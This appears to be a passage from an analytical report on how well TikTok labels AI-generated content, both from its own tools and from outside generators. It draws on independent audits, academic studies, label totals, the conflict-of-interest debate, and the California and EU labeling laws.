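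The result supports TikTok's claim that it labels its own output automatically, but the strength of that support depends on how many in-app clips were tested, and Indicator's summary doesn't include that number. A system that misses a quarter of clips would still have about a 6% chance of labeling all of them if there were ten, and less than a one-in-a-million chance if there were 50. The summary refers only to an "in-app tool", so the result may not apply to AI Alive or to Symphony's advertisements.

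Indicator found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content even from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record, but they did not dispute the findings and said that labeling was a work in progress.

### Labels on AI content from elsewhere

By March 2026, TikTok had become somewhat better at labeling content made with other companies' AI tools. For a second audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. TikTok labeled about a third of those posted there. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. YouTube labeled roughly half, and Instagram labeled only 15 of 105 images. None of the material came from TikTok's generators, so the audit doesn't show whether TikTok was still labeling its own output.

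Some of the failures began with the toolmakers. Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images from its AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. The images did carry a simpler metadata tag defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. IPTC (2026) reported that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognize some of the images and concluded that the three platforms do not check for the tag.

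TikTok's missing labels on OpenAI's files are harder to explain, because those files carry Content Credentials. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled all the OpenAI content in the audit. It does not include TikTok, which had announced two years earlier that it had begun reading credentials. TikTok's software may have failed to read some of them, or the files may have lost them before reaching TikTok. Indicator found that the device used for the upload affected the result.

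Unlike auditors, who know which of their own posts are AI-generated, researchers who study other people's posts have to judge this themselves, but they see more of what ordinary users see. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery, and only around half of those had a label. More than 80% of the AI content in the study was photorealistic, so cartoons, which TikTok's rule exempts, cannot account for most of the missing labels.

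Kuipers (2025) collected more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags from TikTok and YouTube Shorts for a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*. Creators had added most of the labels on the TikTok videos, and TikTok itself appeared to have added very few. Many other videos had no label even though TikTok's guidelines required one. These creators were open enough about using AI to add hashtags like #aiart, so creators who want to deceive viewers probably disclose even less. But TikTok also accepted a disclosure in the post's description, and some of the creators may have thought a hashtag was enough.

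Both studies used data from the first half of 2025, before TikTok introduced its invisible watermark. Neither separates clips made with TikTok's tools from other clips.

A label also has to inform the people who see it. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cited two studies from 2025 in which labels made little difference to how people engaged with posts, or said they would. Kuipers found that labeled TikTok videos had a higher median view count than unlabeled ones, though this doesn't show that the label attracted viewers. But engagement is a poor measure of whether a label works, because someone can learn from the label that AI made the clouds move in an animated sunset and still enjoy and share it. Asking viewers afterward whether they thought the scene was real would be more useful.

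### What the totals leave out

TikTok's own evidence consists mostly of large totals. TikTok reported 1.3 billion labeled videos in November 2025, and C2PA reported over 3 billion labeled pieces of content by July 2026. Both figures combine creators' labels with TikTok's own.

Nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate from the totals, because the number of AI-generated posts on TikTok is unknown. Three billion correct labels would cover three-quarters of those posts if users had posted 4 billion, but only a fifth if they had posted 15 billion. The totals also rise when people post more AI content, and they include any real videos that TikTok labeled by mistake.

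Outside estimates are too far apart to establish what share of all TikTok posts is AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues found AI imagery in about 25% of search results. A year later, Constantin (2026), in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, reported on a study of 10,742 videos by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. Kapwing classed 59% of what TikTok showed to new accounts as AI-generated junk. Search results and a new user's feed are different samples, and neither represents all posts.

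A success rate for the whole platform could also mislead. Suppose TikTok's own tools made 400 of 1,000 AI-generated videos, and TikTok labeled all 400 of those and 200 of the other 600. The overall rate would be 60%. If users then made another 500 labeled videos with TikTok's tools, the rate would rise to 73%, although TikTok would be no better at recognizing other companies' AI. A useful report would give separate rates for videos made with TikTok's tools and for AI videos made elsewhere.

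The most recent figure appears to count something else. Libertad Digital, citing TikTok spokespeople, reported in November 2026 that users had posted more than 5 billion videos made with the app's own filters and generative functions. If TikTok labels all such videos, its total number of labels must also have passed 5 billion. It would then have added about 2 billion in under four months, or about 17 million a day, compared with about 7 million a day over the previous eight months. Growth that fast is possible, but the 5 billion may instead include filters that TikTok doesn't count as AI effects, or the newspaper may have misdescribed a total for all labeled videos.

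### The argument over the double role

Unlike an outside moderator, a company that runs both the generator and the platform knows which clips it made, can refuse a request before any video exists, and can mark every file. It can also label its clips without relying on metadata to survive a transfer between companies. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it to a different platform removed the metadata many services rely on.

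Splitting the roles would give up this advantage. If an unrelated company ran AI Alive, TikTok would have to recognize AI Alive clips the way it recognizes Google's or OpenAI's, and in March it labeled only about a third of the outside material. But a company able to build in safeguards can still release a tool without them, as happened in the Symphony avatar incident.

The main objection concerns money. Tubefilter argued that TikTok's lessons in AI literacy may achieve little while the app keeps making it "easy and profitable to post genAI videos." Stanusch and colleagues wrote more generally that it remains to be seen how well platforms can crack down on mass-produced AI content while they supply generative tools to creators and advertisers. TikTok clearly has a commercial interest in such tools. Hutchinson reported the arrival of a newer video model in its advertising tools eleven days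 before the public checker opened.

Harmful AI content can also draw large audiences. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, researchers found hundreds of accounts that used generative AI to spread anti-immigrant misinformation and sexualized material, including depictions of minors. Their posts drew 4.5 billion views in a month. The entry doesn't say which generators the accounts used, so it is stronger evidence about TikTok as a host of AI content than as a maker of AI tools.

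TikTok also has a financial reason to limit AI content. Donatas Smailys, chief executive of the marketing company Billo, argued in *AI content is about to get labelled, watermarked and scrutinised on TikTok* (Gupta, 2026) that the company is cracking down on AI spam to protect ad performance. That seems plausible, since advertisers don't want to appear in a feed that people have stopped enjoying. Although this is a reason to remove spam, it gives TikTok little incentive to label a polished AI video that viewers like and think is real.

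TikTok also sets the rules by which it judges itself, deciding which of its effects count as AI, how much editing is "significant" and which figures to publish. Chen noted in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (2026) that TikTok had published no accuracy figures for the checker or for a second tool launched with it.

Several experts who commented on Indicator's audits wanted more outside scrutiny, though they were speaking about platforms in general. Claire Wardle of Cornell University said researchers and regulators "can't just assume that because something has been launched, it is working", and called for regular audits. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI also wanted rigorous verification. She asked companies to name any genuine technical obstacles so that others could help, and not to use complexity "as a shield for inaction". TikTok announced in November 2025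 that it was becoming a sponsor of her organization.

Others were blunter about the companies' motives. Hany Farid of UC Berkeley, who co-founded a company that detects deepfakes, said disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organization WITNESS, said technology executives were not taking seriously the damage to people's ability to tell real content from synthetic content. After the March audit, David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI labeling law, said the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". The October result for TikTok's own clips points the other way, since the company did what it had said it would.

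If TikTok labels its own AI output but misses the rest, viewers who get used to seeing labels may assume that a video without one is real. A creator who wants to fool them can exploit that assumption by using another company's generator. Maurice Jakesch of Bauhaus University, quoted by IPTC, warned that incomplete labeling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". Better labels on TikTok's own clips would not solve this problem and could make viewers trust unlabeled videos more.

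TikTok's public statements present making AI tools and policing them as compatible, but don't address the conflict of interest. In 2024 Adam Presser, then TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety, told ABC News (*TikTok to automatically label AI-generated content*) that users and creators were excited about AI, and that the company also wanted people to be able to tell fact from fiction. In November 2025 TikTok announced a test of a control that lets people choose how much AI-generated content appears in their For You feed. This partly answers the concern about a conflict of interest, because a company that only wanted more synthetic video would be unlikely to offer such a control. But the control can presumably act only on videos that TikTok has recognized as AI-generated, so people who choose to see less may still see the ones it missed.

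TikTok has also recently responded with a likeness detection tool. Hutchinson's *TikTok adds new AI transparency and parental controls* (2026) described it as a way to protect creators' intellectual property. Politicians and people with large followings can verify their identity, receive alerts when TikTok finds their likeness in AI-generated content, and report that content. According to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), the rollout would be gradual. Because the tool covers public figures, it would not help a private person whose former partner had animated an old beach photo of them.

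### What the law requires

Until August 2026, much of TikTok's AI labeling rested on voluntary promises. New laws in California and the European Union now impose duties, but they treat companies that make AI tools differently from companies that host the results, and TikTok does both.

California's governor signed the AI Transparency Act in September 2024. An October 2025 amendment widened the law and moved its start to August 2, 2026, according to *California's AI Transparency Act Explained* (Zafar, 2026). LegiPlex, a legislation tracker, summarizes the original bill as requiring covered toolmakers to provide a free public detection tool and let users add a visible notice to what they make. Toolmakers must also attach a machine-readable disclosure. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can enforce the law, Gonzalez reported in Compliance Week.

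The law applies to AI providers that are accessible in California and have at least a million monthly users. TikTok's app has far more users than that, and the billions of videos reportedly made with its AI tools suggest that TikTok would qualify even if only users of those tools count. It is less clear which company would have to comply, given the separate US joint venture and the unnamed model behind AI Alive.

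Ten days after the law took effect, Indicator and WITNESS published a test of how 13 companies were meeting the new detection requirements. They included TikTok because it is a huge platform with its own generative features. Seven of the companies appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that correctly identified all the images from its own generator. Indicator's summary of the 243 tests doesn't give TikTok's result. It is unclear whether the preview of TikTok's checker opened in time for the test, and the finished version came three months later.

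In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires toolmakers to make their output detectable. The transparency rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, and Indicator gives December 2 as the deadline for all providers offering their products in the EU to comply with this requirement. Under the Act's code of practice, 82 signatories made a narrower commitment to provide a public detector. Article 50 should cover TikTok as the provider of AI Alive and its other generators. The requirements do not apply to platforms that only distribute AI-generated or modified content, as Stanusch and colleagues explain, so EBU overstated the Act's scope when it described the Act as requiring labels on all such content.

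For videos made elsewhere, TikTok's duties come mainly from the Digital Services Act. Article 35 of the act lists prominent markings on realistic synthetic media as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks. Kuipers concluded that neither EU law directly obliges platforms to label AI-generated content. TikTok therefore has more specific duties for clips made with its own tools, which it labeled in Indicator's test, than for outside videos, which it more often failed to label.

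Other governments have put more of the burden on platforms. Mantzarlis notes that China began requiring them to review and label AI content in September 2025. California's law has a second phase for large platforms, which had not yet taken effect when Gonzalez wrote in August 2026. He said it would require them to embed AI markers in posts. According to a Washington Post report carried by AI Incident Database, platforms must instead make any information indicating that AI generated or altered a post "conspicuously available". The Post was quoting the law, so its description is probably closer. Under that version, TikTok would have to show viewers the credentials that arrive with another company's video, but it would have nothing to show if the video arrived without such information.
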